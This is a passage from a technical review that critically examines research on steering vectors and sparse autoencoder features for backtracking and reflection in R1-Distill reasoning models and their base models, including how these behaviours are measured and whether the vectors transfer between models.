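The formula gives one candidate vector per layer. Venhoff and colleagues ranked the candidates by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of adding a vector without having to run the model again for each one:

Δ*L* ≈ *u* · ∂*L*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the activation at that layer and *L* is a KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. They averaged the absolute value of this estimate over every labelled stretch in the 500 traces. They skipped early layers where the vector closely resembled the embedding of a particular token, which was a problem in the Llama model but not in the 14B Qwen model. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model, layer 17 of 28 in the 1.5B model and layer 29 of 48 in the 14B model.

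The absolute value discards the sign, so the score measures how much a vector changes the next-token prediction, not whether it makes backtracking more likely. All the behaviours peaked at similar middle layers, which would also happen if those layers were sensitive to any perturbation. Anyone repeating the calculation also needs to define *L* against some reference other than the model's own unaltered output. Divergence from that output is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and the estimate would be zero at every layer.

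### What steering changed

Venhoff and colleagues steered the three models on 50 new tasks and measured the change in the fraction of tokens showing each behaviour. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased those behaviours, and subtracting them reduced them. The paper plots the sizes of these changes but does not give the numbers in the text. It uses GPT-4o's labels both to build the vectors and to score the results, so if GPT-4o consistently mistakes some turn of phrase for backtracking, that error alone could make the steering look successful.

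The knowledge augmentation example, from the 14B model, shows why accuracy needs checking as well. The task is to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Adding the vector makes the model recall far more facts about decks and combinations. Subtracting it produces a short answer that is wrong because the model counts 27 non-heart cards instead of 39.

The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also point in moderately similar directions. Venhoff and colleagues argue from the steering results that the two are still different mechanisms. Their argument would be more convincing with figures showing how much each vector changes the other behaviour. If the cosine similarity between them were 0.4, moving the activations 10 units along one vector would also move them 4 units along the other.

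Ward and colleagues ran the necessary controls for their steering claim. In the Llama model, they compared their backtracking vector, computed from the base model's activations, with the overall average, random noise, amplification of the existing activations, and the vectors for deduction and initialization. The backtracking vector produced far more hesitation tokens than any of these. But random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, while its text remained coherent.

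### Counting "wait" or asking a judge

Ward and colleagues checked how well the word "wait" identifies the sentences that GPT-4o labels as backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63.4% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 64.9% of the sentences it labelled contained the word. Backtracking occurs in fewer than 2% of sentences, so suppose GPT-4o labels 200 in 10,000. About 130 of those would contain "wait" and 70 would not, while another 75 sentences would contain the word but not be labelled as backtracking.

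GPT-4o's labels are sometimes wrong. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences themselves, they judged about 83% of those containing "wait" to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had labelled some of them as something else, such as uncertainty. More worryingly, at the highest steering strength in their table, GPT-4o labelled only 47.7% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. If steering doubled the number of such sentences, the number that GPT-4o labels as backtracking would rise by only about half.

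A model can write "wait" without changing course. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They located every point at which a response reached a candidate answer and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the stretches between answers confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. These results don't cover backtracking before the first candidate answer, where a model may drop several approaches. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for changes of strategy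 partway through and found that they were rare and seldom helped.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) separates the two uses of "wait" by timing. It tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds the point where that probability jumps. A "wait" before the jump tends to reconsider or extend the reasoning, and one after it tends to re-check. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that features active just before the word lead to different continuations, including starting over, recalling a fact and double-checking.

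The word "wait" carries some information about errors. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error into half of a set of otherwise correct partial solutions and had OLMo-3, a model with public training checkpoints, continue them. The base version wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to 73.7% and 25.4%.

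A model can also change course without writing "wait", for example by writing "Alternatively, let *x* = 2*y*" or starting a new equation. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without adopting R1's chatty tone. Kou and colleagues' figures for two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B are consistent with this. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 89.5% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens, while its base almost never wrote it. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which other researchers trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. It didn't use similar phrases instead. These figures don't show how often Open-Reasoner-Zero changes course, but they do show that counting "wait" wouldn't measure it.

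Longer word lists help less than one might expect. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts many phrases that signal a reversal, such as "scratch that" and "on second thought", but "wait" still makes up 87% of the matches.

Labeling sentences with a language model instead of the list is also risky. Kou and colleagues had a panel of ten annotators agree on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language-model judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, and by a second judge's, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but the choice of judge reversed the finding. In a steering experiment, it is safest to label some sentences by hand at every steering strength, because the text changes as the strength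 increases.

### Learning directions from unlabelled sentences

When labels determine which activations are averaged, all of this affects the resulting vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, learned the directions first and brought in labels afterwards. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 training problems from the MATH dataset and split the responses into sentence-length steps at line breaks. They saved the residual stream at each break, where attention can have gathered information from the whole step, and trained an SAE with 2,048 entries on these vectors. They chose a dictionary that is small by the standards of the field, arguing that there are far fewer reasoning behaviours than patterns in language.

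GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work, close to self-verification), backtracking or other. Zhang and colleagues used these labels to choose entries from the dictionary, which had been built without them. They found the entries most active for each label, discarded those that were strongly active for more than one, and averaged the remaining reflection entries into a single direction *w* of length 1.

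To steer, they scaled whatever component along *w* was already present:

*h* → *h* + β*w*(*w*·*h*)

Setting β to −1 removes the component and setting it to 1 doubles it. If *w* = (0, 1), an activation of (2, 1) becomes (2, 0) or (2, 2), while (2, 0) stays the same at any β. Venhoff and colleagues' method would push all of these activations by the same amount. (Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign in the version with adjustable strength, but their worked example and the order of their results fit the plus sign.) On the 2025 AIME, the number of reflection steps changed as follows:

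| β | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The number of reflection steps rises smoothly with β, as expected if the direction affects reflection. But removing the component completely still leaves 81% of the reflection steps, so most reflection does not depend on this direction at these positions. The steering also took place at the final layer, whose output the network converts almost directly into token probabilities. The vector may therefore act mainly by changing how likely the next step is to begin with "Wait", after which the model continues from that word.

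Steering with directions learned from mathematics also changed how often the model backtracked on other problems. On GPQA Diamond, it could raise the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3 or lower it to 6.5. On KnowLogic, a set of logic problems, it could raise the number from 5.4 to 9.4 or lower it to 2.3. Zhang and colleagues report similar control over Qwen3-8B, which is not an R1-Distill model.

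They also looked for a direction without naming any behaviour, by searching for dictionary entries that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these cut reflection steps on the 2025 AIME from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The score fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is one question out of 30. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most re-checking changes nothing, though 30 questions are too few to rule out a real loss.

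Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list gave the same label to more than 85% of steps in every pairwise comparison. But raw agreement overstates how well any method works when one label is common. In the example of 10,000 sentences above, searching for the word gives the same result as GPT-4o on 98.5% of sentences, yet both methods flag fewer than half of the sentences flagged by either. The keyword list also counts "wait" as reflection, whereas Ward and colleagues count it as backtracking, so one paper's reflection direction and another's backtracking direction may describe many of the same sentences.

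In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used much smaller dictionaries, of 5 to 50 entries, on activations averaged over each sentence. They applied them to nine reasoning models, four of them R1-Distill models, and had a language model name each entry from example sentences. Small dictionaries seem to be more reproducible. When they retrained one for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B five times from different random starts, 93.3% of the entries matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

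### Where the direction came from

A vector that reliably controls backtracking in an R1-Distill model could have arisen in several ways. The attribution formula helps distinguish them because the effect of steering is the dot product of the vector *u* and the gradient *g*, which describes how the later layers respond to *u*. If *u* = (1, 3), as in the example above, and *g* = (0, 0.5) for the score of the token "Wait" in the R1-Distill model, then adding *u* raises that score by 1.5.

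The base may have had the same *u* and the same *g*, and fine-tuning only made its activations move along *u* more often. Or it may have had *u* but a *g* close to zero, so that *u* had little effect on its later layers until fine-tuning increased *g*. Or it may have had neither, and fine-tuning on DeepSeek's samples created both. Steering the R1-Distill model raises the score by 1.5 in all three cases, so that result can't distinguish them. The vector could also partly encode R1's first-person style.

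The later paper by Venhoff and colleagues suggests that the history depends on the kind of training. They trained vectors to induce reasoning models' behaviours in the corresponding base models, and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply each one. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for R1-Distill models. They conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, but the smaller gain may also just reflect how poorly a handful of vectors reproduces R1's style. A more direct test is to run the base model on the same traces, compute *u* from its activations, and steer both models with it.

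## Testing whether the base already has the direction

Ward and colleagues ran this test in July 2025. They computed one backtracking vector from the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and another from those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then steered each model with each vector. Both vectors made the R1-Distill model backtrack, but neither had that effect on the base model.

Saying that the base model "already has" backtracking could be any of three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

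| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The base represents it | The base's activations differ before points where a reasoning model would backtrack | A vector or probe built from base activations picks out those points |
| The base can use it | The base's later layers can turn that difference into backtracking | Steering or prompting makes the base backtrack |
| The base does it | The base backtracks on ordinary problems without help | Backtracking appears in its normal output |

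In the attribution formula, the direction *u* describes how a model represents backtracking, and the gradient *g* describes how its later layers respond to that representation. To backtrack, a model needs the representation, the response, and activations that move far enough along *u*. A network could represent an error in a sum without its later layers responding to it.

### Two vectors, two models

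The experiment has five steps.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered them.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack.
3. Ward and colleagues ran both models over these same traces and saved the residual stream at layer 10 of 32, from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence.
4. They applied the difference-of-means method to each model's activations separately, which gave one base-derived vector and one distilled-derived vector.
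5. They added each vector to each model's activations during generation and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| | Steering the base | Steering the R1-Distill model |
|---|---|---|
| Base-derived vector | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| Distilled-derived vector | No backtracking | Backtracking |

The two vectors had similar effects on the R1-Distill model. Ward and colleagues tried all 32 layers, and both vectors worked best at around layer 10. The outcome therefore depended on which model received the vector, not on which model supplied it. If the base-derived vector had failed in the R1-Distill model, the direction would have looked like a product of distillation. If both vectors had worked in the base, distillation might only have made the activations move along an existing direction more often. The result fits a base model that already had *u* but whose *g* was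 close to zero until fine-tuning increased it. Ward and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning repurposing an existing representation.

The vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so these vectors are far more similar than chance would produce. But the models share an architecture and most of their training, and they were reading identical text, so vectors for almost any concept might be about as similar. Ward and colleagues don't report the figure for deduction or another behaviour, which would show whether 0.74 is high for this pair of models.

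The steering result is better evidence of a shared direction. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the distilled-derived one is

*u*(D) = 0.74 *u*(B) + 0.67 *w*,

where *u*(B) is the base-derived vector and *w* is at right angles to it. If *u*(B) and *u*(D) raise the score of "wait" by the same amount, about three quarters of the effect of *u*(D) comes from the component along *u*(B). This is a first-order estimate, and steering uses large pushes, but it suggests that the shared part does most of the work.

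### What the vector might encode

Ward and colleagues' controls all had much weaker effects than the backtracking vector. The noise and amplification controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would work as well, and the deduction and initialization vectors rule out the possibility that any direction extracted from reasoning traces would.

A vector could also work in a trivial way. A vector inserted at layer 10 is still present in the residual stream at the last layer, where it could raise the score of "wait" directly. To test for this, Ward and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion into token scores to an intermediate vector. With *W* as the conversion matrix and *K* as the set of tokens containing "wait" or "but", their measure is

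*s*(*v*) = average of (*Wv*)ᵢ over the tokens *i* in *K*.

Base-derived vectors from the early and middle layers, including layer 10, had no significant positive logit-lens score. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering. The effective layer 10 vector must therefore work through the layers after it. Ward and colleagues infer that it captures something more abstract than a word. That is plausible, but the logit lens only rules out a direct effect on the output. Layer 11 could immediately convert the vector into a signal for "wait", and the score at layer 10 would still be near zero.

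In an Alignment Forum post, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the direction as a concept upstream of backtracking that the base model represents but only the R1-Distill model has learned to use. They investigated whether the concept might be uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

The direction is a poor probe for backtracking. Ward and colleagues subtracted the average activation, measured how far activations lay along the base-derived vector, and found that the direction was active in many different contexts. The R1-Distill model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes did not when it was present. They suggest the direction is one of several signals the model combines.

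A direction can steer a model well even if it predicts the model's behavior badly. As a toy example, suppose a model backtracks when three signals add up to more than 2, and the first signal sits at around 0.8 almost everywhere. Whether the model backtracks then depends mostly on the other two signals, so a probe that reads only the first is nearly useless. Adding 0.3 to the first signal seldom changes anything, but adding 2 triggers backtracking every time. The example matches the finding that the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Steering therefore can't show how much of the R1-Distill model's normal backtracking goes through this direction.

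### Why the null result in the base is weaker

A positive result supports the finding that the base represents something relevant, but the finding that it cannot use this representation rests on the absence of "wait" and "hmm". The R1-Distill model learned these words from R1. Kou and colleagues found "wait" 4.8 times per thousand tokens in its output. A base that began to doubt its work might instead write "Let's check the previous step", which would score zero. GPT-4o's labels have faults, but they might catch such a sentence. It is also a little unclear which words were counted, since the workshop poster by Ward and colleagues includes "but" and the paper's formula does not.

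The base model also has to be solving a problem before it can abandon an approach. Llama-3.1-8B has no instruction tuning, and the paper does not describe how Ward and colleagues prompted it. If it was generating more exam questions instead of a solution, it had nothing to backtrack from. Repeating the experiment with several prompts and reporting how often the base model attempted an answer would make the null result much more informative.

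The slight rise in "wait" under random noise also complicates the comparison between the models. It suggests that the R1-Distill model is close to writing the word at many points, so adding a vector of the same size could affect it more than the base model even if both processed the vector in much the same way. Ward and colleagues report the noise control only for the R1-Distill model.

The base-derived vector has its own limitation because the R1-Distill model wrote all the text used to compute it. The sentence before a backtracking sentence may already mention that something looks odd, and any competent language model's activations would reflect that. The vector therefore shows that the base distinguishes some passages of R1-style prose from others, but not that it forms the same representation while working on a problem itself. To test this, researchers could compute the vector from the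 base's activations on flawed human solutions, then use it to steer the R1-Distill model.

These results all come from one pair of models at one size, and Ward and colleagues call them an existence proof. I think that description fits the finding that the two models share a direction that can cause hesitation, but not the finding that the base model can't use it.

### Steering the base at chosen moments

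Applying a single steering vector throughout is a crude test of what a base model can do, because reasoning might need several different vectors, each applied at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues built a system that does this. They call it a hybrid model, but it doesn't mix the models' weights, so "steered base" is a clearer name.

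The preparation starts with the small sentence-level dictionaries, which sort a reasoning model's sentences into categories. For each category *c*, the team collected the sentences that activated it most strongly, along with the text before them. They then trained a vector *v*(*c*) to make the base more likely to write those sentences, by minimising

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; *h* + *b* + *v*(*c*)).

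Here *x* is the earlier text, *y* is the target sentence and *h* is the base's residual stream about 37% of the way through its layers. All categories share the vector *b*, which the team trained on randomly chosen traces to absorb general habits, such as writing in the first person.

As the base generates text, the reasoning model processes the same text. At selected positions where the two models disagree, the dictionary uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category. A small additional network sets the strength, and the system adds that category's vector to the base's activations. The base then produces the next token with its own weights.

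Venhoff and colleagues measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed:

recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base).

The 2026 revision of the paper covers nine pairings. Four involve R1-Distill models and their true bases, and four involve Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which had only reinforcement learning. The last is QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. These are the results on MATH-500:

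| Base | Reasoning model | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95.3 |
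| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

The average recovery of 11% for the R1-Distill pairs matches the average of their results on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Including the third test set in the results table, another 1,000 competition problems, lowers the average to about 8%. The 76% average for the ORZ pairs includes all three sets.

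Venhoff and colleagues reported different results in the first version of the paper, posted on 8 October 2025. Its abstract gives a recovery of up to 91% with steering on only 12% of tokens. For the Llama 8B pair on GSM8K, steering raised the base from 37.8% to 63.4%, a recovery of 56.1%. In the revision, steering lowers the base in the same pair from 45.6% to 44.0%, a recovery of −3.4%. The title still makes the general claim about base models, but the revised results support it mainly for models trained by reinforcement learning. Anyone citing the October figures for an R1-Distill model should check them against the revision.

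For the Llama pair, the revised result agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding. Their single vector did not make the base model backtrack, and a set of trained vectors, applied with guidance from the R1-Distill model, barely improved the base model's accuracy.

The accuracy gap depends on how well the base has been prompted. Venhoff and colleagues put Qwen2.5-32B at about 61% on MATH-500, whereas Kou and colleagues measured 35.8% in one set-up and 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template. Some scores for the reasoning-trained models are also surprising. Venhoff and colleagues report 93.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek reported 83.9%. Using DeepSeek's score would raise that pair's recovery only to about 9%, so the contrast between the two kinds of training would remain.

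### What the controller borrows from the reasoning model

The base does all the writing, but the system takes a lot from the reasoning model:

- the target sentences used to train the vectors;
- the choice of when to steer and with which category;
- the training signal for the network that sets the strength.

The reasoning model also processes the base's output as it is generated. If its activations select a checking category in response to an error, the base receives a hint that something is wrong. A tutor who only says "carry on" or "check that" can improve a student's score in the same way, by finding the mistakes while the student does the arithmetic. High recovery therefore supports the claim that the base can carry out reasoning steps when prompted at the right moment, but leaves open whether it could tell when they are needed.

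Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too sparse to pass answers to the base, but sparsity alone doesn't settle it. With 15 categories, each choice carries up to 3.9 bits. Steering 12% of a 500-token solution could therefore carry more than 200 bits, and an answer between 0 and 999 needs only 10. A better reason to doubt that answers get through is that the vectors are the same for every problem and were trained on general kinds of sentence, so it is hard to see how they could convey a number.

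Their ablations, which disable one part of the system at a time, are more persuasive. They ran these on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, where the full system recovers about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500:

| Change | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random category at each steered position | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
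| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

The learned directions clearly matter, and so does the choice between them. But none of these four tests measures the shared vector *b* by itself, so some of the gain could come from a general change of style. There are also no such ablations for an R1-Distill pair.

ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering that base recovers 59.8% of its gap to ORZ-32B on MATH-500 but only 14.8% of its gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, even with about twice as many tokens steered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. They acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well for distilled models.

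Unlike the R1-Distill models, ORZ-32B learned from its own output and almost never writes "wait", so its text is probably closer to what the base would write anyway, and a vector trained on that text has less to change. The high recovery for ORZ models is therefore evidence about ordinary reasoning steps, but only weak evidence about the backtracking that R1-Distill models learned from R1.

### Bases that reflect without help

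Some base models reconsider their work unprompted. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the bases of three R1-Distill models. Using a keyword search combined with a language-model judge, they found self-reflection in nearly all of the models.

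Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote that an equation gave no valid solution and suggested checking for an error. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore started from a model that already produced this kind of reflection occasionally. They found more reflection in R1-Zero, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

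These results seem to conflict with Kou and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait", but the difference is largely due to measurement. At a rate of 0.01 per thousand tokens, 500 responses of 500 tokens each would contain two or three instances. Researchers looking for any example would therefore find some, even though the rate is near zero. A base model can also reflect without using the word "wait".

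Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure in *From Emergence to Control*. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of its responses to MATH-500, or three of the 500. In the example they print, step 8 of the model's solution opens with "Reconsider the relationship", which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss.

They then took traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut each one just before a "wait", and had the base continue. The base now reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% of the R1-Distill model's own responses. This is evidence that the base can produce reflection when the preceding text sets it up, though it may only be continuing R1's style. To separate the two explanations, one would also cut traces at points where the R1-Distill model did not write "wait". If the base reflected about as often there, say in 15% of cases, it would be imitating the style; if it reflected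 in only 1%, it would be responding to something specific about the reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues compared the R1-Distill model with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of its true base, so the difference between their two models isn't due to distillation alone. This doesn't affect their finding that a pretrained model can reflect.

They compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at identical tokens, such as full stops, that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens. Matching the tokens removes one difference that could produce a spurious direction. In a two-dimensional map of layer 15, the two groups separated in both the base and the R1-Distill model. Such maps can exaggerate or distort separation, so a probe tested on new problems would be stronger evidence that the base already represents the difference.

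Steering with the resulting vector improved the accuracy of models that had no reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500, and its average response grew from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. Appending "wait" to make it continue raised accuracy to only 46.0%, with an average of 3,986 tokens. The models and outcome measures differ from those behind the null result for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two findings may not conflict. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and response length for the steered base models, but not how often they reflected.

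A gain in accuracy can also come from something other than reflection. Liu and colleagues showed that these bases are sensitive to prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% on MATH-500 with R1's template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with no template. A vector that only nudged a base towards answering properly could plausibly add 12 points. Counting reflections in the steered output and comparing against random vectors would help identify the cause.

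A base model can learn to write "wait" from very little data. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 64 correct traces whose sentences opened with the word, and the model then wrote it 1.6 times per thousand tokens. With 512 traces, the rate was 7.52. Reinforcement learning then almost eliminated the word in both cases, and the 512-trace model's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Since the word is easy to teach and unnecessary for a large gain in accuracy, its appearance after distillation is weak evidence about how much of the underlying mechanism was new.

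The same tests would give different results on more recent bases. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after its initial pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage of training that included reasoning traces. All four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested also use the word regularly. A direction found in bases like these could come from earlier reasoning data. The 2024 bases of the R1-Distill models hardly ever write "wait", so they suit this comparison better, although nobody outside Alibaba and Meta can inspect their full training data.

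## Comparing sparse autoencoder features before and after distillation

Ward and colleagues needed sentences labeled as backtracking to find their direction. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so comparing dictionaries from a base model and its R1-Distill version might reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. Galichin and colleagues made this comparison on the Llama 8B pair and concluded that reasoning features appear only after reasoning training. That seems to contradict the finding that the base model already has a direction that can cause backtracking. Much of the disagreement comes from how Galichin and colleagues decided whether two models share a feature.

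### Scoring features by the words around them

The SAE covers layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Of its 65,536 features, about 85 are active on a typical token, and together they account for 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Checking every feature by hand would take too long, so Galichin and colleagues needed a score to pick candidates.

Galichin and colleagues based the score on ten words. They used OpenThoughts-114k, which includes both standard worked solutions and R1's traces for the same problems, to find the 40 words whose frequency rose most from the solutions to the traces. They then filtered out words that are common in Google Books and chose ten of the rest by hand. The extended version of the paper lists them: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but", which the filter would have removed, because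 earlier research links it to reasoning. They count "but" and "another" only when capitalised.

This list covers much more than hesitation. "Therefore" usually introduces a deduction, and "let me" can open almost any step.

For each feature *i*, let *m*ᵢ(R) be its average activation near these words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, and let *m*ᵢ(N) be its average activation everywhere else. The score is

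ReasonScoreᵢ = [*m*ᵢ(R) / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(R)] · *H*ᵢ^0.7 − *m*ᵢ(N) / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(N).

The two fractions are the feature's share of all activation near the words and its share elsewhere. *H*ᵢ is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words:

*H*ᵢ = −(1 / log 10) Σ *p*ᵢ(r) log *p*ᵢ(r),

where *p*ᵢ(r) is the fraction that falls near word *r*. It equals 1 for a feature that is equally active near all ten words and 0 for a feature that is active near only one.

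Suppose the average activations of all features add up to 20 in both kinds of position, and one feature averages 0.6 near the words and 0.1 elsewhere. Its shares are 0.030 and 0.005, and its score depends on how many of the words it responds to:

| Feature is equally active near | *H* | *H*^0.7 | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words | 1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Five words | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.018 |
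| Two words | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| One word | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |

The entropy term therefore rules out features that detect only one word. But if a model nearly always starts backtracking with "wait", a feature specific to backtracking would also get a low score. ReasonScore is better at finding general features of R1's deliberative prose than features specific to backtracking.

Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3%, or 200 features. They then read the passages where each feature was most active and looked at which output tokens it made more likely. They kept 46 features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They say the other 154 may also contribute to reasoning, but their activation patterns were too ambiguous to classify.

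GPT-4o grouped the features by how steering with each one changed the model's output. According to the extended version by Galichin and colleagues, it put only five in the group for self-correction and backtracking, and another five in a mixed group that includes effects on how formal or conversational the text sounds. So even after the manual selection, some features may have more to do with R1's writing style than with its reasoning.

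### What steering with the features achieved

To steer, the team added a feature's direction to the activations, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation. Galichin and colleagues report these results:

| Feature | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Thousands of tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12.4 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11.1 |
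| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14.1 |
| 25953 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 12.8 |
| 46691 | 56.7 | 94.2 | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12.0 |

The unsteered model solved 16 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Four of the seven features each raised that score by one problem, and the best feature raised it by four. With only 30 problems, the standard error of a score at this level of accuracy is about 9 percentage points. Scores improved with all seven features, but every improvement is measured against the same unsteered run, so if that run was slightly unlucky, every feature looks better than it is.

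MATH-500 has enough problems, but the team also used it to choose the features. They steered with each of the 46 features separately. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The team then ran the full evaluation on the nine that helped and on feature 3942, which shortened responses. If steering did nothing and MATH-500 scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 46 runs would still score a little more than 2 points above the average, which is about the size of the largest gain in the table, 2.2 points.

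Galichin and colleagues did not use AIME or GPQA Diamond to choose the features, so these benchmarks are a fairer test. Six of the seven features raised the GPQA score by 1 to 4 points. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported 46.6% on AIME, 91.0% on MATH-500 and 54.0% on GPQA for the same model without steering. The best steered GPQA score in the revision only equals that earlier unsteered score. The results may not be fully comparable, because the first version gives single-attempt accuracy and the revised table gives majority votes over four responses. But an appendix lists the revision's unsteered scores as single-attempt accuracy. If the appendix is right, the unsteered baseline changed between versions by about as much as most of the steering gains.

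Galichin and colleagues interpret the results as showing that amplifying these features prolongs reasoning and that longer reasoning goes with higher accuracy. Feature 61104 doesn't fit this interpretation. It produced the largest gain on AIME even though its traces were slightly shorter than the unsteered model's, and it also shortened traces on the other two benchmarks. The table has no row for a random feature, so it's unclear how much of the change is specific to the 46 features.

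One example in the extended version does show steering correcting a mistake. The problem asks how many faces a toy can have, given two choices each for eyebrows, ears, lips and shoes, one pair of eyes, and three hairstyles or none. The unsteered model leaves out the bald option, multiplies incorrectly and answers 24. The steered model counts baldness as a fourth hair option and correctly gets 16 × 4 = 64. But the unsteered answer is brisk and formal, while the steered one opens with "Alright, so Tom got this". Steering may have made the model overlook less, or it may have switched the model into R1's chatty style, which includes longer working.

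### Changing the model and the text separately

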